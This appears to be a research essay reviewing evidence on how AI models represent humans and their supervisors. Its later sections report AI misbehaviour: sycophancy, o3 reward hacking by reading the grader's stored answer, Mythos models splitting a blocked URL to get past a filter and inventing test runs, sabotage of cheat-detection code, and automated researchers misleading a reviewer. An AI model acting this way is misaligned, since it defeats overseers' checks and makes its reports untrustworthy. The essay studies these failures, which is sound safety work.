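AlphaZero represents much of what people know about chess. The best evidence on whether it also represents the people who play chess comes from Maia, a network with nearly the same design that learned from human games instead. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared how often different programs predicted the move a person played in an online game.

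Stockfish matched the human move 33–41% of the time, depending on how far ahead it searched and how strong the player was. Leela, an open-source program built like AlphaZero, reached 46% at best. Weakening the engines did not make their play more human. The versions of Stockfish that searched furthest ahead best predicted players of almost every level, including fairly weak ones, because even weak players often find the good move. An engine can therefore predict people's good moves well without any information about people.

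Maia consists of nine networks, each trained on 12 million chess games between players of similar strength. Its best accuracy at predicting human moves was nearly 53%, and each network did best on players close to the level it was trained on. No version of Stockfish or Leela matched a particular skill level in this way. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting moves of almost every quality, including large blunders. The networks for weak and strong players chose the same move as each other more often than either chose the same move as any engine, so human play seems to be distinctive and to change only gradually with skill.

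Maia's accuracy at predicting human chess moves fell by 5–10 percentage points when it was allowed to search through the consequences of moves, as AlphaZero does. Search leads it to choose better moves, which people play less often.

Later versions of Maia predict human moves more accurately. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report 57.1% accuracy for Maia-3 on a standard set of positions, compared with 51.6% for the original networks. Accuracy near 100% is unlikely, since two players of the same strength often choose different moves. GPT-3.5, a general language model from 2022, scored 53.7% on the same positions, beating both the original Maia and its successor Maia-2. However, it had an advantage over those two because it was given the moves that led up to each position.

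Predicting a particular chess player's moves used to take at least 5,000 of their games. According to *Matilda* (2026), a system called Maia4All can now do it from about 20 by starting from similar players. This is worrying if it carries over to supervision, because a rater who marks a few hundred programs would supply more than enough examples to reveal their blind spots.

These results support a distinction between concepts useful for playing chess and facts about human players, which the OpenAI sentence does not make. The structure of chess favours concepts such as material and king safety, so a program can arrive at them without human data. The threats a club player will overlook depend instead on human eyesight, memory and habits, which a program has no reason to represent unless it has to predict people or deal with them.

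### A trap that beginners can see

A superhuman program can also lack a concept that people find obvious. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly from its own games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacking program let KataGo form a group of stones in a closed loop, then slowly surrounded it. In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move, but later lost a large group. An expert player on the team judged that a human could easily see and avoid the trap. Looped groups are normally very rare, and KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs of this kind struggle to judge whether they are safe.

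KataGo could not play Go without something that works like the concept of a safe group. But its version fails on shapes that were rare in training, while the human version, which people can state as a rule and check by counting, still works. A later study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), tested several defences, including training on the attack itself, and found that newly trained attackers still beat all of them.

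The appendix to OpenAI's paper included the hope that a concept such as honesty would extend to new cases the way people would want. KataGo's concept of a safe group did not extend that way, even though KataGo had played vastly more Go than any human. For alignment, this is a reason to doubt that good performance on ordinary cases proves that a model has the human concept.

### Models that become less human-like as they improve

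Games are narrow, and the programs that play them have little contact with people. Language models, by contrast, learn from human writing. As they grew larger, they at first processed language more as people do, as one might expect from that training, but the trend reversed as they grew further.

The usual test compares how long people spend on each word with how surprising a model finds it. The surprisal of a word is

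surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding text)

People tend to read a word more slowly when it has high surprisal, a measure of how improbable the word is in its context. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) tested 13 models from two families on two sets of reading times. Within each family, the better a model was at predicting text, the worse its surprisal values fitted the reading times.

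The largest errors involved names. Suppose a small model gives a scientist's surname a probability of 1/1,024, and a large model, whose training data included the full name many times, gives it 1/4. The surprisal falls from 10 bits to 2, but most readers have never heard of the scientist and still slow down at the surname. Oh and Schuler suggest that larger models memorise so many sequences that their predictions no longer resemble a person's.

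Vision research shows a similar pattern. For most of the 2010s, networks that recognised objects more accurately were also better at predicting how neurons respond in the inferotemporal cortex, the part of a primate's brain most involved in recognising objects. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley et al., 2023) reported that this relationship had reversed, with more accurate networks now predicting the neurons' responses less well. The more accurate networks relied on different parts of an image from those that drove the neurons. When the researchers trained networks to attend to the parts of an image that people find important, the trade-off between accuracy and predicting neural responses disappeared.

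In a third line of work, researchers have tested whether networks and people fail on the same images. In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) compared 32 networks with people on distorted or altered pictures. They used κ, the measure of overlap beyond chance that Goel and colleagues later adapted for language models. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.32. Networks overlapped much less with people than people did with each other, but they overlapped a great deal with other networks, even ones trained by quite different methods.

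People and networks also made different mistakes. As the researchers added noise, people spread their wrong answers across many kinds of object, while each network increasingly gave a single answer whatever the object was. One network favoured "knife" and three others favoured "clock". Networks also relied more on texture than people do, so they were more likely to call a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant.

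These networks are old. A follow-up by the same group, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), found that networks trained on far more images often made mistakes somewhat more like people's, though a substantial gap remained. So greater ability does not always make a model less human-like. The kind of training also seems to matter. Memorising more names makes a language model less like ordinary readers, while seeing a wider range of images may make a vision model more like ordinary viewers.

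### Whether representations converge

The best-known claim on the other side is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper of that name. They argue that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text, because both kinds of data come from the same world. This is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the paper supports it with measurements.

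Huh and colleagues used about a thousand captioned pictures to compare vision models with language models. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented as most similar to the picture's own caption. If three of those ten captions belong to the ten similar pictures, the score for that picture is 0.3. Better language models had higher average scores with vision models, but the highest averages were only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement with much still unexplained.

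Later tests have given mixed results. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) provided perhaps the most impressive support. It showed that one text model's representations can be translated into another's without any examples of the same text in both. This is possible only if the two models arrange meanings in a similar way. However, all of these models were trained on human text, so the similarity could come from the text as well as from the world.

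*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is more critical, finding that some common measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the data and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations then disappeared, but models still agreed about which items are neighbours. For example, two models may agree that a spaniel is close to a terrier without agreeing on how far either is from a lorry.

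Models' representations could converge strongly with each other without converging on human ones, and could even move further from them. Geirhos and colleagues found that the image networks they tested made mistakes much like each other's but unlike people's. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes.

Developers can also train a model to be more human-like. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues used a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Vision models tend to do badly when this depends on a broad distinction, such as the one between animals and tools. The team adjusted one model to match the human choices, used it to produce a large number of simulated judgements, and trained other models on those. These models then judged more like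 people and did better at several ordinary vision tasks, including some with unfamiliar kinds of images.

This supports the hopeful reading of the OpenAI sentence. A fairly small amount of human data was enough to reorganise the models' existing representations, and making the models more human-like did not make them less capable. But people agree on simple similarity judgements, such as whether a dog is more like a cat or a hammer. Nobody has shown that the same method works for judgements that people usually get wrong, or for values on which they differ.

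### Centaur and its critics

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) introduced Centaur, the most ambitious attempt to model people directly. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments on gambling, memory, learning and many other topics. The transcripts cover more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices.

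Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the original Llama did and, in nearly every experiment, better than psychologists' specialised models. It also generalised to changed cover stories and to some tasks that were not in its training data. After fine-tuning, its activations predicted the brain activity of people doing similar tasks better than before, although it was not trained on brain data.

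Critics have mostly objected to the claim that Centaur captures cognition. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his co-authors found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, whereas people typically manage about seven. Other researchers replaced a task's instructions with an order to always give the same answer, and found that Centaur often still made the choices the original participants had made. It had apparently learned patterns in those choices without needing to understand the task.

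These objections are serious if the goal is to explain the human mind, but they are much less reassuring for anyone worried about imitation. A model does not need a human memory to learn which answer its supervisor will give, since patterns in the supervisor's past choices may be enough. Llama already predicted people fairly well before fine-tuning, and Centaur needed only a small set of added weights. This suggests that the pretrained model already had much of what it needed to predict people, in a form that training could easily use. The result is some of the better evidence for imitation saliency, though Centaur was trained only to predict people, so truth was never a competing training target.

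### Predicting people without thinking like them

Centaur's results and the reading-time results measure different things, though they seem to conflict. Oh and Schuler used the probabilities a model assigns to words as a stand-in for a reader's expectations, while Binz and colleagues trained a model to predict what a person would do. A large language model that assigns a high probability to a scientist's name might still answer correctly if asked whether an average reader would pause at it.

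*Maia-2* (2024) describes a single chess model that receives the players' ratings along with the position and predicts the move that someone of that strength would make. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, asked what happens inside the model when the rating is low. It might stop representing the threats that weak players miss, or it might still represent them and predict the bad move anyway.

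They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating but found the best move at higher ones. They trained probes for 172 concepts, such as whether a given piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. When Maia-2 imitates a beginner who is about to lose a knight, its activations still encode that the knight is under attack.

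Jiao and colleagues then tested whether this information was usable. They froze the whole network except for its last layer, which turns activations into moves, and retrained that layer to pick the best move, using a separate layer for each concept. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layer was trained only on activations at the highest rating, with no examples of the network imitating a weak player. Steering the network by strengthening features related to the relevant concept was less effective, raising the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

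The experiment has limits. The concepts describe the current position, so nobody knows whether long plans are preserved in the same way. The researchers also picked positions that the network could solve at a high rating, retraining the last layer required the right answers, and Maia-2 is not superhuman. Still, this is the clearest case so far of a model that predicts human mistakes without making them internally, and it fits what Mallen and colleagues found when their models answered for the mistaken Bob.

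The truth could still be found in Maia-2 while it imitated a player who had missed it, which is good news for elicitation. But training on weak players' labels could favour imitation, because Maia-2 can produce a weak player's move without losing that information.

The less a model's own processing resembles a person's, the more it needs a separate representation of people to predict them. A small language model that assigns low probability to the same words that surprise human readers can use its own predictions as a forecast of theirs. A larger model has to represent what readers know separately from the information it has itself. Collin Burns suspected that the models of 2022 had no separate feature for their own beliefs, only one for something like what a human would call true. If so, the two should become distinct as models grow more capable, making it possible to choose between them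 but also to choose the wrong one.

Ma and Peters (2020) use a related argument in *A neural network walks into a lab* to defend superhuman networks as models of people. Psychologists have long started with "ideal observers", models that make the best possible use of the available information, and added human limits such as noise or poor memory until the predictions fitted people's behaviour. A superhuman model could likewise represent its supervisors as its own understanding minus certain things they miss, and it would then need very little extra information to imitate them.

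### When training moves from human text to reinforcement learning

Developers now give language models a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining, much of it on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. A model rewarded for passing a program's tests gets no reward for predicting what a person would have written. The training resembles AlphaZero's in that way, and the chess results suggest that, on its own, it would lead a model to keep or discover concepts that help with the task, only some of which people share. It would give the model no incentive to learn about human mistakes.

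Language models have already learned to predict people, but it is unclear how much of this ability remains as they become more capable. One hint comes from *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), which describes LLAMIA, a system that connects a language model to the internal states of a chess program. LLAMIA was not trained on human moves and learned partly through reinforcement learning, yet twelve skilled players identified it as a machine in only 39% of trials. When told to play at a lower rating, its attention shifted to different parts of the board, and it blundered under time pressure.

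This seems to contradict the lesson of Maia. The language model was probably trained on a lot of text about how people play chess, and applied that knowledge to a task for which it was given no examples. Seeming human to 12 opponents is also an easier test than predicting their next move. Even so, if this training explains the result, reinforcement learning on a task does not remove a model's knowledge of people, and the model can apply that knowledge to new tasks.

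The source of the reward should strongly affect how a model represents people. When people, or models trained on their ratings, give the scores, a model scores higher by predicting what people will approve of, so its representation of people stays useful and may become more accurate. When a proof checker gives the scores, that representation is only left over from pretraining. The same model may go through both kinds of training, in sequence or mixed together.

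This would be inexpensive to study in chess. Researchers could take a network like Maia-2, which predicts human moves, and continue training it through self-play until it was superhuman. They could measure how well it still predicted human blunders when given a low player rating and, once that ability had faded, how many human games it took to restore it. If a few hundred games were enough, the network's representation of human players would have survived in a form that training could easily recover, even though the network had long stopped playing like them.

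## Cases where a model represents what people want but acts otherwise

A model's representation of what people want helps them only if it governs what the model does. Researchers have found many models that can describe good behaviour accurately but still behave badly. Training can cause this by rewarding whatever raters approve of, or a score that the model can raise by cheating. It can also bring out the wrong character from the many that the model learned to represent from human writing.

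### Approval without correctness

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and the chatbot learns to score well with it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what this does to people's ability to spot mistakes. They distinguish three rewards:

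- R* is whether an answer is correct.
- R_human is whether a person with limited time judges it correct.
- R_train is an automatic stand-in for that person, which is what the training raises.

If people fall for confident arguments, R_train will probably have the same weakness. Training can then raise R_train and R_human while R* does not change.

The team used two models with seven billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the question-answering model, the team tried two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on such arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. Because people wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, R_train rewarded a program for passing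 the two simplest tests in a set that averaged 34. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

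| | Questions, verdicts on arguments | Questions, chatbot preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Human error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Human error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Change in wrong outputs accepted | +24.1 | +23.5 | +18.3 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. In the first, people did worse than chance. The question-answering model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. The programming model's code became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

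This is good evidence that training for approval can make approval diverge from correctness, but it does not show that the models represented which answers were wrong. They were small and may not have done so. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that detects sabotage planted in code, with a score of 99.3% where guessing would get 50%. On the models trained with RLHF, it did no better than chance. Perhaps these models had no internal representation of misleading anyone, or had one that the probe was not trained to find.

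Sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, provides clearer cases. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues asked chatbots factual questions and then challenged their answers. The chatbots often apologised and gave up correct answers. Part of the cause was the training data, in which people were more likely to prefer replies that matched their own views. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

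Newer models can still make statements that contradict what they represent internally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports a test in which the model is first asked what it believes and then pressed to contradict itself. Mythos 5.1 contradicted its stated beliefs more often than other recent Claude models. For example, it would write that the moon landing was faked if the operator's instructions called for it. In its written reasoning, it recognised that the claim was false but treated the request as fairly harmless.

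This model may not have been ignoring what people want, since the operator had asked for the false claim. A model that serves both an operator and a user has to represent the wishes of both and decide which to put first. The same model was less sycophantic overall than earlier ones in Anthropic's automated tests, so giving in to operators and flattering users do not always go together.

### Cheating that a model can identify as cheating

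Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In an early example, a program learned to play a boat-racing game by circling and hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. It had no concept of a race, so it could not have known what its designers wanted. Language models, however, can reward hack even when they can tell that the user would not want it. In June 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It described models that cheated on programming and AI research tasks and, when asked, acknowledged that this was not what the user wanted.

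In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. The scoring program had already computed the right answer to check o3's result. o3's code searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it, and also disabled the step that made the time measurement accurate. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that any comparison between its output and the right answer came out true.

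METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan for the graphics chip followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also tested added instructions on another task, running each version of the prompt 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thinks it could probably tell that this story was made up.

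How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and in about 30% on another, where it could read the scoring program. On one task it eventually cheated in every run. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compares five OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025 on adapted versions of such tests. Again, o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

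o3 may not have known it was cheating. On some tasks, it consistently answered that its plan followed the user's intention. It may also have treated the tests as puzzles in which finding a loophole was part of the challenge. And METR asked about the plan after o3 had made it. When o3 answered that the plan went against the user's intention, it showed that it could recognise the plan as cheating, but not that it had done so while planning.

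METR attributes the behaviour to o3's training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour gets a high reward, and cheating often does. METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so it must have learned to cheat earlier, probably while training on similar tasks. Humans who did METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. However, they also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

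Cheating has become less common in some newer models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 had the next lowest rate, about 30%. Even the 10% looked like a grading error at first, because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed innocent, but the numbers in those descriptions differed from the ones in the code. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so they may behave better in tests than elsewhere.

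### What activations contain while a model breaks the rules

Researchers can avoid the after-the-fact problem by examining a model's activations at the moment it misbehaves. Anthropic has begun publishing such findings in its system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, describes rare cases in which early versions of the model broke rules. In one, a safeguard stopped the model from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the request. In episodes like this, features associated with concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active, even where the model's text left its intentions unclear.

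Anthropic studied Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, with a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short English descriptions. An AI investigator searched transcripts of suspicious behaviour for places where the descriptions did not fit what the model had written.

In one case, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable. Its next command contained the same address, cut into pieces so the filter would not recognise it. The tool described the activations at that point as "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". In another case, the model received a placeholder where an image should have been and described the missing image in detail, while the tool repeatedly produced descriptions of fabrication.

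In a third case, the finished solution to a programming task was in the project's history, and nothing forbade the model from looking there. The model used the solution, justified its choices as ordinary good engineering, and did not mention the source in its final report. The tool's output described the justification as needing to look like good practice and not just like matching the grader.

Anthropic found the same kinds of behaviour in an early version of Mythos 5.1. The model rewrote the computer opponent of a browser game in two ways and reported that one had won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run anything. The tool's descriptions at the words "in my runs" included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

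Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate. A description shows that the activations are associated with an idea, not that the model is reasoning about it or acting on it. The investigator also looked only at transcripts that other checks had already flagged, so these cases don't show how common such mismatches are. But the web address is strong evidence even without the tool, because there is no innocent reason to split an address after a filter has blocked it.

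Some failures look similar but seem to come from a model's mistaken beliefs. Mythos 5 once had to search a collection of papers exhaustively but stopped after one search. The descriptions suggested that it believed it was about to run out of tokens, when it had 2.43 million left. If so, it stopped because of that false belief. In a group of cases, Mythos 5.1 took a consequential step that nobody had requested, while its activations represented the user as having approved it. There the model seems to have misrepresented what the user wanted, and better elicitation would only have brought out the mistake.

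Anthropic monitored its staff's ordinary use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses, always to finish the user's task. It was more often dishonest by omission. In programming tests where the files contained the solution, it used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

### A model that represents its grader

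While training Mythos 5, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes seemed to take account of how it would be graded. The resulting analysis is some of the most direct evidence so far on imitation saliency in a frontier model. The analysis used a somewhat different version of Mythos 5, so the final model may behave differently.

In many of the programming tasks used for training, another AI model graded how the work was done and presented. The researchers translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript into English and checked the descriptions for references to a grader. They classed cases as passive if the activations represented only that a grader existed, and as exploitative if the model seemed to be considering how to please it. Both were much more common in tasks that Anthropic had classified as easy to exploit, and exploitative cases hardly occurred in other tasks.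 Both became more common as training went on, though passive cases increased more. The model almost never mentioned a grader in its text.

To test whether this affected the model's behaviour, the researchers needed a direction to steer along. They recorded the model's activations at the end of a phrase saying that the assistant is writing code, and at the end of versions adding that it would be graded or that it was exploiting an AI judge. The differences between these activations gave them three directions. They made a fourth for comparison, using two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

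Steering against the grader directions made the model less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or announce that it had followed the instructions. Its reward for conduct also fell, most of all with the most specific direction. The programs themselves changed little. So the model had learned habits that its grader rewarded, and a representation of the grader helped produce them.

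This matches the theory in several respects. The supervisor's taste was predictable, the model came to represent the supervisor more strongly as training continued, and this representation earned reward. But the model mostly represented being graded rather than the particular mistakes a grader would make, and the effects were superficial. The grader was also a language model, which may be easier for Mythos 5 to predict than a person.

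The representation of the grader was much weaker when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work. This could mean habits learned for the grader partly disappear outside training, which would be a problem if the habits were good. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common but the representation weakened only slightly, so something else about the training tasks must have contributed to them.

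### When training brings out the wrong character

A model trained on enough text to represent honest, careful people has also been trained on text about villains, and a little further training can make it act like one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The model then gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave people, in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with practically none before the training.

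The researchers then changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class. The code was the same, but the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The misbehaviour apparently depended on what the code implied about whoever had written it.

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a helpful character over a malicious one, and a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to slip in a flaw without mentioning it. Two such examples multiply the odds of malice by 50 × 50 = 2,500, which makes the malicious character 2.5 times as likely as the helpful one. If the user had asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it, so the odds would not change. Real training does not calculate odds like this, and Betley's model still answered normally most of the time, but the example explains why the reason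 for the request matters so much.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found something like this character inside GPT-4o. The team used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after training on bad examples. One of the features that became more active responded most strongly, in ordinary documents, to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore it, even when those examples had little to do with the bad ones.

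So after the bad training, the model probably still represented how a decent assistant behaves, but it had become more likely to act as a different character. Similarly, the models that Mallen and colleagues trained could give Bob's wrong answers while still representing the truth.

Reward hacking can trigger the same change. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The researchers repeated the training with a prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. As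 with the security class, what the model learned from the behaviour depended on what the behaviour implied about the character.

This makes the cheating by o3 and later models more worrying than the individual cases suggest. If a developer repeatedly rewards a model for doing things the model represents as forbidden, the model may learn that it is the kind of character who does forbidden things. Anthropic analysed grader representations in Mythos 5 and found no signs of this, but the analysis did not include the most direct test, which would be to steer the model towards exploiting its grader and look for other misbehaviour.

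### Steering during training and rewards from internal features

If a represented character can take over a model's behaviour, developers might be able to control the model through that representation. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated way to find the directions for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. A language model writes instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The direction is then the difference between the average activations in the two cases:

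v = average of z with the trait − average of z without it

Moving a finished model's activations away from v weakens the trait, but can also make the model less capable. The researchers got better results by steering the model towards the bad trait while training it on bad data, then stopping the steering when training was over.

Suppose the training data rewards a shift of five units towards sycophancy. In ordinary training, the model's weights change to produce that shift. If steering supplies the five units during training, the data puts little pressure on the weights to change in that direction, and the shift disappears when the steering stops. Steering during training preserved the models' general knowledge better than steering them afterwards. But the developer has to know in advance which trait to guard against, and the experiments used models with only seven or eight billion parameters.

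Another option is to use an internal feature as a reward. If a probe can detect when a model represents its own statement as false, training could reward the model for avoiding or correcting such statements, even when no human knows whether they are true. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried a version of this in *Features as Rewards* (2026). It used probes on Google's Gemma 3 to identify claims that were probably made up and rewarded the model for correcting them. When used with the probes, the trained model hallucinated 58% less.

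Anthropic has so far avoided training models to score well on its own safety probes. It ran the probes on every transcript during most of the later training of Mythos 5, and sometimes fixed training problems that they revealed, but it says that it never used their scores directly as a training signal. A model rewarded for passing an honesty probe could earn the reward by being honest, or by representing its lies in a form that the probe does not detect. In the second case, developers would lose one of their few ways of noticing the lies.

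### Whether the concept survives being optimised

Burns and colleagues state that their approach assumes a concept elicited from a model will hold up when training optimises for it. Most of the evidence so far suggests that whether it does depends on how strongly training optimises for the concept and how many different things the training measures.

The reward model based on chatbot preferences had partly learned which answers people like. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues optimised a model against it, people liked the model's answers more, but the answers were no more accurate. A concept of "correct" taken from inside a strong model might withstand more optimisation than one learned from ratings, but it would still be an approximation that a model could be optimised to exploit.

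METR makes a similar argument about punishing cheating. An obvious remedy for o3's behaviour is to have a second model look for cheating and lower the reward when it finds any. This discourages cheating but also rewards cheating that the second model cannot detect. OpenAI has found that such training sometimes leads models to cheat in ways that are harder to spot. METR would rather use the second model to find loopholes and close them, so that training never rewards subtle cheating. It regards open cheating as useful because anyone can see that something is wrong.

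### Fixes from automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes the largest set of attempts to restore good behaviour. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in open models with two to seven billion parameters. Five copies worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and saw how the results scored on three to five benchmarks. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The researchers forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model and rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

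The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect score rather than what the same model could achieve with correct labels. The overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 50%, 80% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 43%. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

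| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Saying what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group affect the answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | 57% |
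| Power seeking | Harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Claims that the given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Confident answers without the knowledge | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

The best methods also improved results on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In nearly every case, the models also behaved better in Petri, a test in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour in long conversations. Improvements from optimising against only one benchmark did not carry over, which supports the view that a concept survives optimisation better when training measures it in several ways.

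This is the best support in recent work for the optimistic reading of the OpenAI sentence. About 74% of the methods used examples written by the target model itself, and none had a stronger model to imitate. For sycophancy, nearly all the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. According to Anthropic, Claude produced cleaner examples by steering the model's activations away from sycophancy while the model wrote them. A model cannot learn good behaviour from its own answers unless it can already produce that behaviour, so the training mostly elicited an existing ability.

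The results for deception and reward hacking fit this explanation best, because a model that states something it represents as false already has the information needed for an honest answer. Sycophancy is harder to explain this way, because a model with two billion parameters may often be right to lower its confidence in an answer when a user disagrees, and training cannot supply information the model lacks. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so 26% and 96% are not strictly comparable.

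Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed methods, each working for up to eight hours. Claude's best method beat the best human one on all seven problems the researchers chose. Chen and colleagues do not consider the comparison fair, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because Claude's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so is partly due to luck.

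The study also produced new examples of the behaviour it was meant to fix. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, Claude resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied the format of a benchmark while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer who had to approve its plans. In its written reasoning, it worked out how to defend a forbidden plan as something more general. None of the methods reported as the study's best came from cheating.

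Finally, the team tried the approach on a much stronger model, using Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best data set from more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training. That data set had only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data.

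So few examples could hardly have taught the model what good behaviour is. Some of that knowledge may have come from its initial training, which included material related to alignment. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than the model it was training, and it chose the training data using the same Petri scores that measured its success. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training METR blames for o3's cheating.
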